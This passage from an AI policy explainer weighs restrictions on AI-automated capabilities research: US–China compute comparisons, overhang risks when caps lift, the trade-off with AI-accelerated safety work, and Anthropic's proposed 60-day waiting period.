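Rivals may also refuse to comply. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Once AI does much of the research, that computing power increasingly supplies the researchers too. If US companies spent 15% of their computing power on improving capabilities and Chinese companies spent 64%, the United States would still devote about twice as much to it.

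That comparison treats each country as a single developer. Parrack considers that China might pool its chips while US companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls might fail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that US restrictions would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This effect would last only while Chinese companies rely on American work.

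International limits would solve more of the problem but are harder to achieve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies some leverage in the specialised supply chain for AI chips, but is pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries. That leverage would weaken if better software let developers do more with the chips they already had.

A restriction can lead to faster progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it, and if developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A cap on research computing carries this risk because the chips still exist. If a company went from using 15% of its computing power for research back to 64%, its research computing would immediately more than quadruple. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the jump.

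AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, so restricting its use could delay the work that would make the restriction unnecessary. Whether a faster loop helps depends on how much of the safety work AI can do. Suppose making a new kind of system safe takes 24 months, half of which is outside testing and deliberation that AI cannot speed up. If AI makes everything else four times as fast, the safety work takes 15 months, but capability advances during those months by as much as it would have in 60 months at the old pace. Without the speedup, it would have advanced by only 24 months' worth before the safety work was done.

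Anthropic's waiting period is meant to avoid this trade-off by barring a new model only from research aimed at improving capabilities, so safety researchers could start using it at once. People still disagree about how much time those researchers need. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. A 60-day waiting period, which delays superintelligence by about four months in Gould and Bostock's test, would provide much less time than either of them describes.
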